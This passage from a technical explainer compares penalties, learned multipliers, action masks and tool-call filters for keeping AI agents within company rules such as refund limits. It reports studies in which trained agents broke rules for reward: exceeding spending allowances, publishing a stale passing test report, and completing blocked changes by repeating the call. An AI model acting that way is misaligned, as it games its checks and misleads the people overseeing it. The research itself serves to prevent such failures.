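The all-or-nothing result depends on every conversation offering the same gain of 0.4. In practice the gains will vary. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, a fixed penalty of 0.792 makes the violation worthwhile in exactly the top 1% of conversations, without randomising. A fixed penalty can then meet the limit, but someone has to find the right value. The violations will also be concentrated in the conversations where breaking the rule gains the most, and those may be the ones the retailer cares about most.

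### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general, where developers usually add a requirement to the training loss with a fixed coefficient. They claim that a stated limit makes a model easier to hold to account, and they also give a mathematical argument and a practical one.

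The mathematical argument rests on a small example. The goal is to choose *x* between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss, cos(*x*), while keeping the violation, sin(*x*), at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is *x* = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos(*x*) + *c* sin(*x*) instead. This curve arches upwards between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at one end or the other, and no coefficient *c* gives π/6. For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the violation is at its maximum of 1. For any *c* above 1, it is at 0, where there is no violation but the loss is at its maximum.

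Adjusting the coefficient during training works here, but not with the simple multiplier update, which either oscillates or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, and the method then reached the right *x* at every limit they report.

The practical argument concerns the cost of tuning. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active, and searched for a penalty that would achieve this. Seven complete training runs were necessary:

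| Run | Penalty coefficient | Connections active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped within one percentage point of the target, so the final network slightly exceeds the limit. The experiment is good evidence that it is hard to predict what outcome a coefficient will produce. The evidence that overshooting does much harm to accuracy is weaker, since accuracy on the training data was 99.97% with a quarter of the connections active and 99.99% with half.

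A second experiment does show a disadvantage of fixed coefficients. A simple classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values both as fixed coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier. No coefficient brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. Of the 20 step sizes, 15 reached the 70% target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest coefficient that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83.

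Companies should compare methods by the total cost of producing a finished agent. Updating the multiplier lengthened a run by about 5% in one experiment and under 2% in the other, far less than the time needed for six extra runs. This difference would matter a great deal to a company training a large language model.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold, and that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that the damping that prevents this has its own settings. They add that a model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness.

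### Does the mathematical argument apply to reinforcement learning?

In the cosine example, *x* has to be a single number, but an agent can randomise, and a limit on expected violations applies to the average. If a coin toss chose between *x* = 0 and *x* = π/2, the average violation would be 0.5, which is the limit, and the average loss would also be 0.5, much lower than the 0.87 of the best single number. Randomising can therefore achieve trade-offs between loss and violations that a fixed coefficient can't.

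Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The duality gap is the difference between the best value within the limit and the value of the Lagrangian at the best penalty. In the refund example, the Lagrangian at a penalty of 0.4 is 0.600 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604 for every violation rate. This equals the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. In the cosine example without coin tosses, the best penalty is 1, where the Lagrangian is 0.5 and the gap is about 0.37.

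The proof describes each strategy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Mixing two strategies' frequencies in any proportion gives the frequencies of some strategy, and both the task reward and the violations are averages weighted by these frequencies. The curve of best trade-offs therefore has no inward dents, so every point on it is optimal for some fixed penalty. Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalties and constraints give the same set of best trade-offs.

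The theorem needs bounded rewards and at least one strategy that stays strictly within the limits. For a neural network, the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any strategy. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks in use may be too rigid to do so, since they output only the average of an action and sometimes its variance. A language model is less restricted because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next token.

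The duality gap can also be nonzero when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible environments. A retailer that trains its agent in a simulated shop, and wants its limit to hold even if real customers differ from the simulated ones, is closer to this case than to Paternain's.

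A zero gap guarantees that, at the best penalty, the agent's highest penalised score equals the best score possible under the constraint. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right behaviour, because at a penalty of 0.4 any behaviour is optimal for the refund agent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the paper that proved the theorem, develops this objection. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best strategy is to choose at random between the two available moves, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the maximum possible. If one region's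 weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights are 1, every strategy scores the same.

They prove that every strategy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best penalty weight. But many other strategies may maximise it too, and picking the right one can be as hard as the original problem. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, reach a related conclusion for a wider class of problems, which includes constrained ones: no reward function that stays the same over time can express them.

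Adjusting the penalty during training doesn't fully solve this. In the region example, the penalty rises and falls around 1, and the agent switches between extremes. Averaged over training, it spends the right amount of time in each place, but the split is wrong at any given moment. A developer who stops training and deploys the agent gets whichever extreme it happened to be at. The refund agent, for example, could end up always paying.

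Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training the agent with the current penalty multiplier as an input, so that it learns the best behaviour for each value, and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They prove that the limits then hold on average over an unlimited run, with a task reward close to the best possible.

At the retailer, the agent would become stricter after a run of unapproved refunds and more lenient after a period without any, so how it treated one customer would depend on what earlier customers had received. The compliance check would also have to keep running in production to supply the violation rate, whereas with a fixed penalty the retailer can turn it off after training.

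The mathematical case against fixed penalties is therefore weaker in reinforcement learning than in the cosine example. It applies to rules that allow some violations, and mainly when many situations offer the same gain from breaking the rule. When the gains vary, a fixed penalty can produce violation rates between never and always. The argument about the effort of tuning penalties applies to reinforcement learning with fewer qualifications.

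### Keeping the price under control

When the penalty weight lags behind the agent's behaviour, both can oscillate. The agent violates the rules, the weight rises well past the threshold, the agent becomes strict, the weight drifts down, and the violations return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names this oscillation as the main hidden difficulty of a method that otherwise needs few changes to existing code. One remedy, borrowed from industrial control, is to adjust the weight according to the current excess of violations over the limit and how fast that excess is changing, as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the simple update and the earlier remedy are special cases of it. This controller was tested only in simulation.

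The relative speed at which the agent and the penalty weight are updated also matters. Paternain and colleagues describe the common arrangement, in which the agent learns quickly and the penalty weight changes slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues for the reverse. In its simulation of a single choice between two actions, a slow penalty weight made the agent swing between the extremes, while a fast one let it settle on the right mixture, though slowly. The post states that it lacks a complete proof.

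GRPO complicates the choice of penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Girgis and colleagues show that if the program first adds up the task reward and all the penalties, changing one rule's multiplier changes that standard deviation, and with it the effective weight of the task and every other rule. A rule's effective weight also depends on how much its violations vary within the group. In a group of 64 attempts, a rule broken once has a standard deviation of 0.12 and a rule broken 32 times has one of 0.5, so at equal multipliers the rarer violation gets about a quarter of the weight. To fix this, they standardise the task reward and each rule separately, then apply the multipliers.

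Separate standardisation also changes any threshold calculated beforehand. In the lamp group, the penalty must now weigh at least 0.49 times as much as the task reward for the referral to come out ahead, instead of 0.4 times. The figure would be different in another group. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

They tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's route from camera images. They set limits of 1% each on scenes with an at-fault collision, scenes where the car left the drivable area, and scenes where it drove in the wrong direction. The table compares the results on real test scenes with those of the better of two fixed weightings:

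| | At-fault collision | Left drivable area | Wrong direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1% | 1% | 1% | |
| Fixed weights | 6.8% | 23.5% | 2.9% | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.774 |

The learned multipliers did better than the fixed weights on every rule but made less progress along the route. The comparison slightly favors the learned multipliers, since a longer search might have found better fixed weights. A third design, which set the whole reward to zero after any serious violation, scored 0.612, lower than the model's 0.651 before reinforcement learning. This is perhaps because an attempt got the same zero reward whether it broke one rule or four.

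Even the best of these agents left the drivable area seven times as often as its limit allowed. On a harder set of artificial scenes, it left the area 17% of the time. A constraint level is a target for training, so a company still has to measure whether the agent meets it.

### Averages and absolute prohibitions

Suppose the retailer's agent meets its limit of 1% and handles 10,000 requests for large refunds a month. It can then pay 100 of them without approval and stay within its specification. An agent that maximises task reward under this limit will use the allowance, because the violations earn it more reward. Girgis and colleagues saw this in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Under separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards the 1% limit during training. The researchers count this as a success because the agent was using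 its allowance.

Occasional violations are reasonable for some company rules. A retailer may be content if 2% of refund confirmations go out late, and an agent that always sent them on time might waste effort doing so. The refund rule is different because the finance department never agreed to 100 exceptions a month.

An average violation rate can also hide violations that are concentrated among a few customers. An agent with an overall rate of 1% could follow the rules with most customers but always break them with the few who threaten to dispute the charge with their bank. The company can set a separate limit for each group, but only if it has identified the group beforehand.

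If the retailer wants a rule never to be broken, it can set the limit on violations to zero. The choice between a penalty and a limit then matters much less. In the refund example, any fixed penalty above 0.4 makes zero violations the best strategy, so the penalty doesn't need precise tuning. Even in the cosine example, every coefficient above 1 gives the point with no violation. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism. These methods penalize only the amount by which a limit is exceeded. When the limit is zero, every violation exceeds it, so an ordinary compliance penalty is one of these methods.

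If the limit on violations is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because each update adds the violation rate and subtracts nothing. A neural network usually gives every available action some probability, so occasional violations will keep raising the multiplier. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires that some agent can stay strictly below the limit, and no agent can have fewer than zero violations. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the agent can't satisfy the constraint.

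For a prohibition, a fixed penalty is a sensible choice if the designer can set an upper bound on the reward the agent could gain by breaking the rule. A learned multiplier is useful mainly when nobody can set that bound, because it can find a large enough penalty during training. With either method, the agent loses more reward than it gains by issuing an unapproved refund, but it can still issue one. If even one unapproved refund is unacceptable, something outside the learned policy has to block it.

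## How do run-time filters and action masks work?

An action mask can stop an unapproved refund just before the agent chooses, and a run-time filter can stop it just after.

In the earlier example from Huang and Ontañón, the network gives each of four actions a score of 1.0, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into equal probabilities. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax runs. The table shows the resulting probabilities and how much each score changes after the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, using a step size of 1.

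| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the invalid action gets no gradient, so its underlying score stays at 1.0 while the scores of the second and fourth actions fall to 0.67. Removing the mask at this point would make the invalid action the second most likely of the four, with a probability of 0.23.

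Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a correct policy gradient for the masked agent, so training works as usual. The program must use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the agent. When Huang and Ontañón used the mask only to choose actions, the agent needed 49% of the training time to solve their largest task, compared with 18% when they used it for both.

A mask also needs at least one permitted action. If the rules forbid all four, each gets the same huge negative score and the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25, as if there were no mask. A business agent can avoid this by always having a permitted fallback action, such as handing the conversation to a person.

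### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action in their resource-gathering game. At each step the agent had to select a unit by its position on the map, and usually only two positions held a unit it could use.

On a map of 10 × 10 squares, the masked agent scored 40, while none of the penalised agents averaged more than 0.5. A random selection on this map is valid only about one time in 50, so the penalised agents rarely found a reward to learn from. With a penalty of 1, the agent stopped making invalid selections and scored zero. On a 4 × 4 map, where one selection in eight is valid, the agent with a penalty of 0.01 also scored 40.

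Without its mask, the trained agent scored lower on the 10 × 10 map, at about 26, and again selected invalid actions, as on the largest map. It still did far better than the penalised agents.

This comparison is weak evidence about company rules, because the game's invalid actions were impossible, whereas an unapproved refund is possible and often profitable, so the penalty for it has to outweigh a real gain. But a refund agent has plenty of permitted actions, so a penalty is less likely to keep it from finding any reward.

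Masks are common in industrial scheduling, where most actions are impossible at any given moment. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) train an agent that assigns jobs to factory machines. An agent trained with an ordinary mask doesn't learn the rule it enforces, so they also test a method that lowers the scores of invalid actions during training to teach the network the factory's fixed constraints. They use an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns.

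### Masking a language model

A language model has no fixed list of actions to mask. It writes a tool call in pieces called tokens, and whether "refund" is permitted may depend on an amount it hasn't written yet. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by masking the tokens of forbidden calls as the model writes and making the tokens of useful calls more likely. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often lack when they rent a model from a provider. For such models, MENTOR works as a filter and reports problems with a call as text.

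The running example is an agent that books business trips. It must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The program tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

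### Masking, replacing and projecting

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues divides methods with hard safety guarantees into three kinds. All of them rely on a safety function, which returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in the current state and 0 if it can't.

- **Masking** lets the agent choose only among verified actions.
- **Replacement** lets the agent choose freely, then swaps an unverified action for a verified one. The substitute can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback.
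- **Projection** swaps an unverified action for the closest verified one, according to some measure of distance.

For the unapproved $350 refund, replacement could send the request to a manager. Projection would probably reduce the refund to $200, the closest permitted amount, so the customer would receive a partial refund that nobody had decided to give. Projection works better for steering angles and motor speeds, and according to the survey, many sets of separate actions have no sensible measure of distance.

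The three kinds also differ in how many actions they check. A mask checks every available action at every step, while replacement with a fixed fallback checks only the action the agent proposed.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms. None of the protected agents broke the safety rules, while the unprotected agents still did so after their training had settled. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task. Projection sometimes failed to find a solution because of small numerical errors, so it needed a fallback.

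### What the guarantee assumes

The survey defines an action as safe only if every state it could lead to obeys the rules and also offers at least one safe action. This lookahead guarantees that a system that starts in a verified state always has a safe action available.

Suppose the retailer adds a rule that a cancelled order must be refunded in the same conversation. A customer wants to cancel a $350 order, and no manager has approved the refund yet. Cancelling breaks no rule at that moment. But if the manager then refuses, the agent can't comply with both the refund rule and the approval rule, and the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A filter that checks one call at a time would allow the cancellation and then block the refund. A filter that looks ahead would block the cancellation until the approval is on file.

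MENTOR applies this idea to tool calls. It models the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. Before any conversation starts, it computes which calls would make a later violation unavoidable. It also blocks the agent from ending the task before it has met every obligation, such as making a required booking.

This kind of guarantee holds only if the filter's model of the environment covers everything relevant to safety. If the retailer's payment service retries after a timeout and pays twice, a filter designed for one payment per call will approve refunds that exceed the limit. The filter must also observe the state correctly, so an outdated approvals table undermines the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the rules in the safety function.

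Translating the written rules is therefore a weak point. In MENTOR, one language model translates the manual into logic, another writes test cases, and a third resolves conflicts between the two outputs. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the outputs doesn't prove the translation captured every requirement. During the task, another model turns the user's request and some tool results into facts for the logic. If that model makes a mistake, even an exact rule can return the wrong verdict.

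A safety function can also be too restrictive, since it rejects every action it can't verify. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever. The retailer's equivalent would be an agent that sends every refund to a manager.

### Gates written as code

The simplest filter for a tool-calling agent is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database and returns "allow" or "reject". In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four such filters on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The filters blocked ineligible cancellations, wrongly priced baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read.

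The airline's tools carry out any properly written call, even one that breaks the airline's rules. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. With the gates, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. The gates made no extra model calls, so they added almost no delay.

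Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o-mini came from the cancellation gate, which was right in all 161 of its interventions. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. A company that looked only at the total improvement would have kept this second gate, even though it mostly blocks legitimate work. Counting blocks doesn't reveal such mistakes either. *POLAR* (2026), which describes another filter for tool calls, reports 1,745 blocked decisions, but its benchmark scores only the outcome of each task, so it can't show how many of those blocks were mistaken.

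Blocking a bad call doesn't complete the task. On the 26 airline tasks where a gate intervened at least once, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of the attempts still failed. Reddy and colleagues also found that gates added little in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. A company that controls its own tools can often build such checks into them.

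A company must also decide what happens when the gate breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a gate crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. If the retailer did the same, an outage of the approvals database could let every large refund through. Rejecting calls during an outage would prevent violations of the rule, but customers with approved refunds would have to wait.

### Block, warn, repair or escalate

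When a filter objects to a call, it can respond in several ways:

| Response | What happens to the $350 refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The filter refuses the call and gives a reason | The agent retries the same call or gives up |
| Warn | The filter objects but lets the agent insist | The agent insists |
| Repair | The filter changes the call, for example the amount | The customer gets something nobody chose |
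| Escalate | The filter holds the call and asks a person | Nobody is available |

A company can assign a different response to each rule. Elkoussy and Perez define a hard stop, which ends the run, and a soft block, which lets the agent try again but becomes a hard stop after a set number of attempts. A third setting blocks the call with a warning, but if the agent's next call is identical, the filter treats it as a deliberate override and carries it out. This setting could suit a rule with many legitimate exceptions, but under the refund rule, an agent could issue a blocked refund by repeating the call.

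*Agentao* (2026), a system for running tool-using agents, allows each tool call, denies it or asks for confirmation. It runs fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission such as "this agent may issue refunds" can't override them.

Anand and colleagues found that agents can get stuck repeating blocked calls when the filter doesn't suggest an alternative. MENTOR therefore suggests a call that would make progress, such as checking the distance before booking. If only the details of a call are wrong, a solver looks for permitted values. For example, when the agent requests business class without an urgent reason on record, the filter can suggest economy. This is safer than changing the refund to $200, because the traveller still gets the flight.

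### Rules that depend on the conversation

Code works well for checking balances, dates and approvals, but poorly for rules such as "the customer must agree before the agent books", because people can agree in many different ways. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check the facts in the database and a model to estimate the probability that the action is acceptable, which must exceed a set threshold.

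*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model as the filter. Before any call that changes a record, the model reads the whole conversation, the airline's rules and a checklist that another model drew up from those rules. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing.

The researchers show that 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. The booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it, so a filter that sees only the call must allow it in both cases or block it in both, and will be wrong in one. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of their filter, the agent failed in all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With the conversation visible, it succeeded in 26% of such attempts.

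The next table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts. ToolGuard is an earlier system that turns written rules into code and doesn't read the conversation.

| Agent | No filter | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gain came almost entirely from refusals. The agent should refuse the request in 24 of the tasks, and all three agents did so every time with PolicyGuard. The agent should make a change in the other 26 tasks, but GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five of them, with or without the filter. ToolGuard cut Claude's result on these 26 tasks from 13 to five because it blocked so much legitimate work.

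PolicyGuard also blocked some legitimate changes. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the filter rejected the booking because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without the filter but only once with it. Some errors came from the generated checklist, which left out one rule and listed three free bags instead of four for certain passengers. The filter can also approve actions it should block. In one case it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the payment tool then rejected the card.

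The filter added 13 to 45 seconds to an average conversation, depending on the model, and less than two cents in fees. Using a smaller model as the filter for GPT 5.4 removed nearly all of the delay, but the success rate dropped from 58% to 52%, the same rate as ToolGuard's.

Much of the delay comes from the reasoning the model writes before its verdict. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, built at the bank Capital One, that judges user requests against whatever rules a company supplies. Without written reasoning, the model took 2.6 seconds per request and had an average accuracy score of 89.3 out of 100. With reasoning, it took 11.6 seconds and scored 89.7. When it decided for each rule whether to reason, it took 7.5 seconds and scored 90.3. Leaving out the reasoning therefore saved most of the time and lowered the score by about one point at most.

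### Steps that leave no call to check

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change a record, so it can miss a step that the agent leaves out. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, an agent that handles an overdue bill must:

1. check that the bill is overdue and how much the customer owes
2. send a payment request
3. tell the customer to look for the request
4. take the payment once the customer accepts
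5. check that the bill is now marked as paid before telling the customer so

A filter can check the earlier steps when the agent tries to take the payment. The last step comes after the payment and may not be followed by another change to the records. Some technical support tasks involve no changes to the records, because customers adjust the settings on their own phones.

A filter can also leave a transaction unfinished. In the bill example, the payment request marks the bill as awaiting payment, and the rules allow only one bill in that state at a time. If the filter stops the agent after step 2, the customer may be unable to pay another bill until someone clears the first.

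Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove that even a perfect filter can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure correctly only if it runs before every action that could be the first mistake. Their system turns the written rules into a flowchart and records the progress of each customer request. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a language model follows the flowchart to the first unfinished step and generates an instruction for what the agent should do next.

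The results below again show the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and filter. The last column counts the rules that require one step to follow the outcome of another.

| Tasks | No filter | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 2 of 43 |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 1 of 28 |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 27 of 50 |

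The large gain is in telecom, where more than half of the rules concern order. The retail differences are small enough to be chance.

An agent can also reach the correct outcome after skipping a step, so the researchers checked the order of events in 160 telecom conversations for each system. The agent reached the right outcome by the right procedure in 17.5% of conversations without a filter, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent skipped a step or took one out of order in more than a third of the conversations that ended correctly.

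Checking before every reply is slow. The average retail conversation took 194 seconds with PolicyGuide, compared with 35 without a filter, and the checks cost about $0.34. A retailer whose rules resemble the benchmark's would gain little from the added time and expense. Kang and colleagues also audited 18 failed conversations and attributed ten to the filter handing the customer to a human too early.

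PolicyGuide also enforces its rules only loosely. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then stops intercepting changes until the next message so that the agent doesn't get stuck. An agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call can complete the change. It also lets the conversation continue if the checking model fails. PolicyGuide could remind the retailer's agent to send a written confirmation after a refund, but the $200 limit would still need a coded gate that checks every attempt.

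## Does a compliance penalty teach an agent to follow the rules?

A compliance penalty mostly does teach an agent to follow the rules in experiments where the compliance check catches every violation and the agent also earns reward for its work. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies of small language models. Shen subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any trajectory that breaks a rule, while *RLVP* penalizes the individual action that breaks it. In both studies, agents trained with the penalty still broke rules, but much less often than agents trained on the task reward alone.

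### Tasks where breaking the rule pays

An agent with nothing to gain from breaking a rule may comply even without a penalty, so each of Shen's tasks includes a profitable violation. In the API tasks, which are the computing tasks mentioned earlier, the agent has a list of jobs to finish before a deadline and can run them locally or send them to a paid outside service. Requests beyond the authorised allowance produce more output.

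Before accepting a task, Shen runs its compliant and violating reference trajectories through the same tools that the agent will use. The task is accepted only if the violating trajectory scores above a calculated upper limit on compliant scores. For some API tasks, the calculation ignores job dependencies and the capacity of each account, but keeps the deadline and the total allowance. Ignoring constraints cannot lower the best possible score, so a violation that beats this limit must outscore every compliant trajectory.

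The gain from breaking a rule is sometimes small. In one billing task, the best compliant run scores 0.87 and the reference run, which breaks a rule, scores 0.91. Shen's penalty for any trajectory with a violation is 1, or 25 times this difference.

A language model turns each simulation into a workplace task for about two cents, taking the setting and vocabulary from a randomly chosen text. Many tasks come in pairs that differ only in how much the rules allow. An agent that learned to avoid violations by never using the paid service would do badly on the version with the higher limit.

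### Training with and without the penalty

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The agent's instructions always included the rules. The table shows the results on 24 pairs of API tasks, with two attempts at each version.

| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the rule, low limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
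| Attempts with a proven profitable violation, low limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, low limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, high limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Attempts that lawfully used the extra allowance, high limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent more productive but much less compliant. A developer who tested it only on the high-limit tasks would have found nothing wrong, because it did almost all of the work on those tasks and broke no rules in 48 attempts.

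With the penalty, the agent exceeded the low limit in four of 48 attempts. It did only slightly more work than the base model on these tasks, but the task-trained agent's 0.908 isn't a fair comparison because part of it came from unauthorised requests. The high-limit tasks are better evidence that the penalty didn't simply make the agent overcautious, because its work there rose from 0.834 to 0.965. In one pair of tasks, the agent sent 9 requests under the low limit and 17 under the high one, both within the rules.

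In the API tasks, the agent still did real work when it broke the rules. In Shen's repair tasks, by contrast, the agent has to fix a piece of software and publish a test report. Its score depends on the report, so it can gain by publishing an old one that shows a pass. After training on the task reward alone, the agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts, up from one, and its score came close to the maximum. Even under looser rules, an independent measure of its repairs fell from 0.926 to 0.208. An agent trained with the penalty broke no rules in 48 attempts. Its repair measure under the looser rules was 0.813, so the penalty prevented the sharp drop, though the agent still repaired less than the base model.

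Task-only training also introduced new violations. On nine of the API tasks, the base model followed the rules in all 36 attempts, while the task-trained agent broke them in 32 of 36.

Making such conflicts rarer in the training data delayed violations in Shen's experiment but did not prevent them. Shen mixed tasks that had a profitable violation with ordinary ones and applied no penalty. When the conflict tasks made up 25% of the mixture, the agent committed profitable violations in 18.8% of low-limit API attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained for equally long on conflict tasks alone. But the mixed-task agent's rate kept rising with further training and reached 97.9% after 128 updates. By then it was doing all of the work on the high-limit tasks.

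### Adding the penalty late

Shen also took an agent that had already learned to exceed its limits and continued its training, either on the task reward alone or with the penalty. On the API tasks, the agent broke the rule in 44 of 48 attempts with the task reward alone and in 34 (71%) with the penalty. On tasks about dividing a budget over several periods, the figures were 43 and 31. The late penalty barely reduced productivity, but the agent still broke the API rule far more often than one trained with the penalty from the start, which did so in 8.3% of attempts on similar tasks.

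GRPO is a likely explanation, although Shen doesn't test it. If an agent breaks the limit in 92% of attempts, and the violations are spread evenly over the tasks, about half of all groups of eight contain no compliant attempt. The penalty then lowers every score in the group by the same amount and cancels out, while the task reward still favours the attempts that got the most done. At the base model's rate of 27.1%, such groups almost never occur. For a retailer, this is a reason to include the penalty from the start of training rather than adding it after tests reveal a problem.

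### Does the agent learn the rule or something broader?

Company rules change, and so do the approvals that agents depend on. Shen therefore tested the agents from the API and budget tasks on release tasks, which they had never seen. In these tasks, the agent prepares a product for publication. After its test report passes, the owner changes the testing rule, and a later review replaces the conditions of approval. The agent must renew both the report and the approval before publishing. Similarly, a customer at the retailer might add an item to an order after the manager has approved the refund.

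The table shows how often each agent finished the task without breaking a rule. Shen did not report the base model's result for the third kind of task.

| Tasks | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing test rules and approvals | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with permissions withdrawn and later restored | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| An approval that itself creates new duties | – | 27.1% | 62.5% |

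All the agents in the first two rows did the work perfectly, so they differed only in whether they followed the rules. The jump from 53.1% to 89.1% somewhat exaggerates what the penalty taught, since task-only training had made the agent worse than the base model. The gain over the base model is 22 percentage points, which is still notable for an agent trained only on spending limits. But when permissions also came and went, the agent broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts.

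Training on the repair tasks carried over less. On new budget tasks, the agent trained this way broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts, compared with 46 for the task-trained agent. This was the same rate as the base model, although slightly fewer of the violations were profitable.

Changes closer to the training tasks caused fewer problems. In training, a single limit had covered all accounts together. When Shen gave each account its own limit, the agent with the penalty broke the rules in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the base model and 78 for the task-trained agent. These comparisons use only one trained agent per method, so a second training run could give noticeably different numbers.

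### Penalizing one action instead of the whole conversation

Shen's penalty lowers the reward for everything in a trajectory, including the twenty sensible steps before an unapproved refund. *RLVP*, written partly at Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers, scores individual actions instead. A program checks each action as the agent takes it. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to that action's tokens. If it completes a required step, such as an identity check, its tokens receive a credit. The training program standardises these scores and the task-outcome reward separately, then adds them.

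As with the four identical lamp refunds, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores the same. A separate score for the agent's actions can supply the missing differences. Suppose the retailer's agent changes a customer's address in four attempts and skips the identity check in two of them:

| Attempt | Outcome | Outcome advantage | Rule score | Rule advantage |
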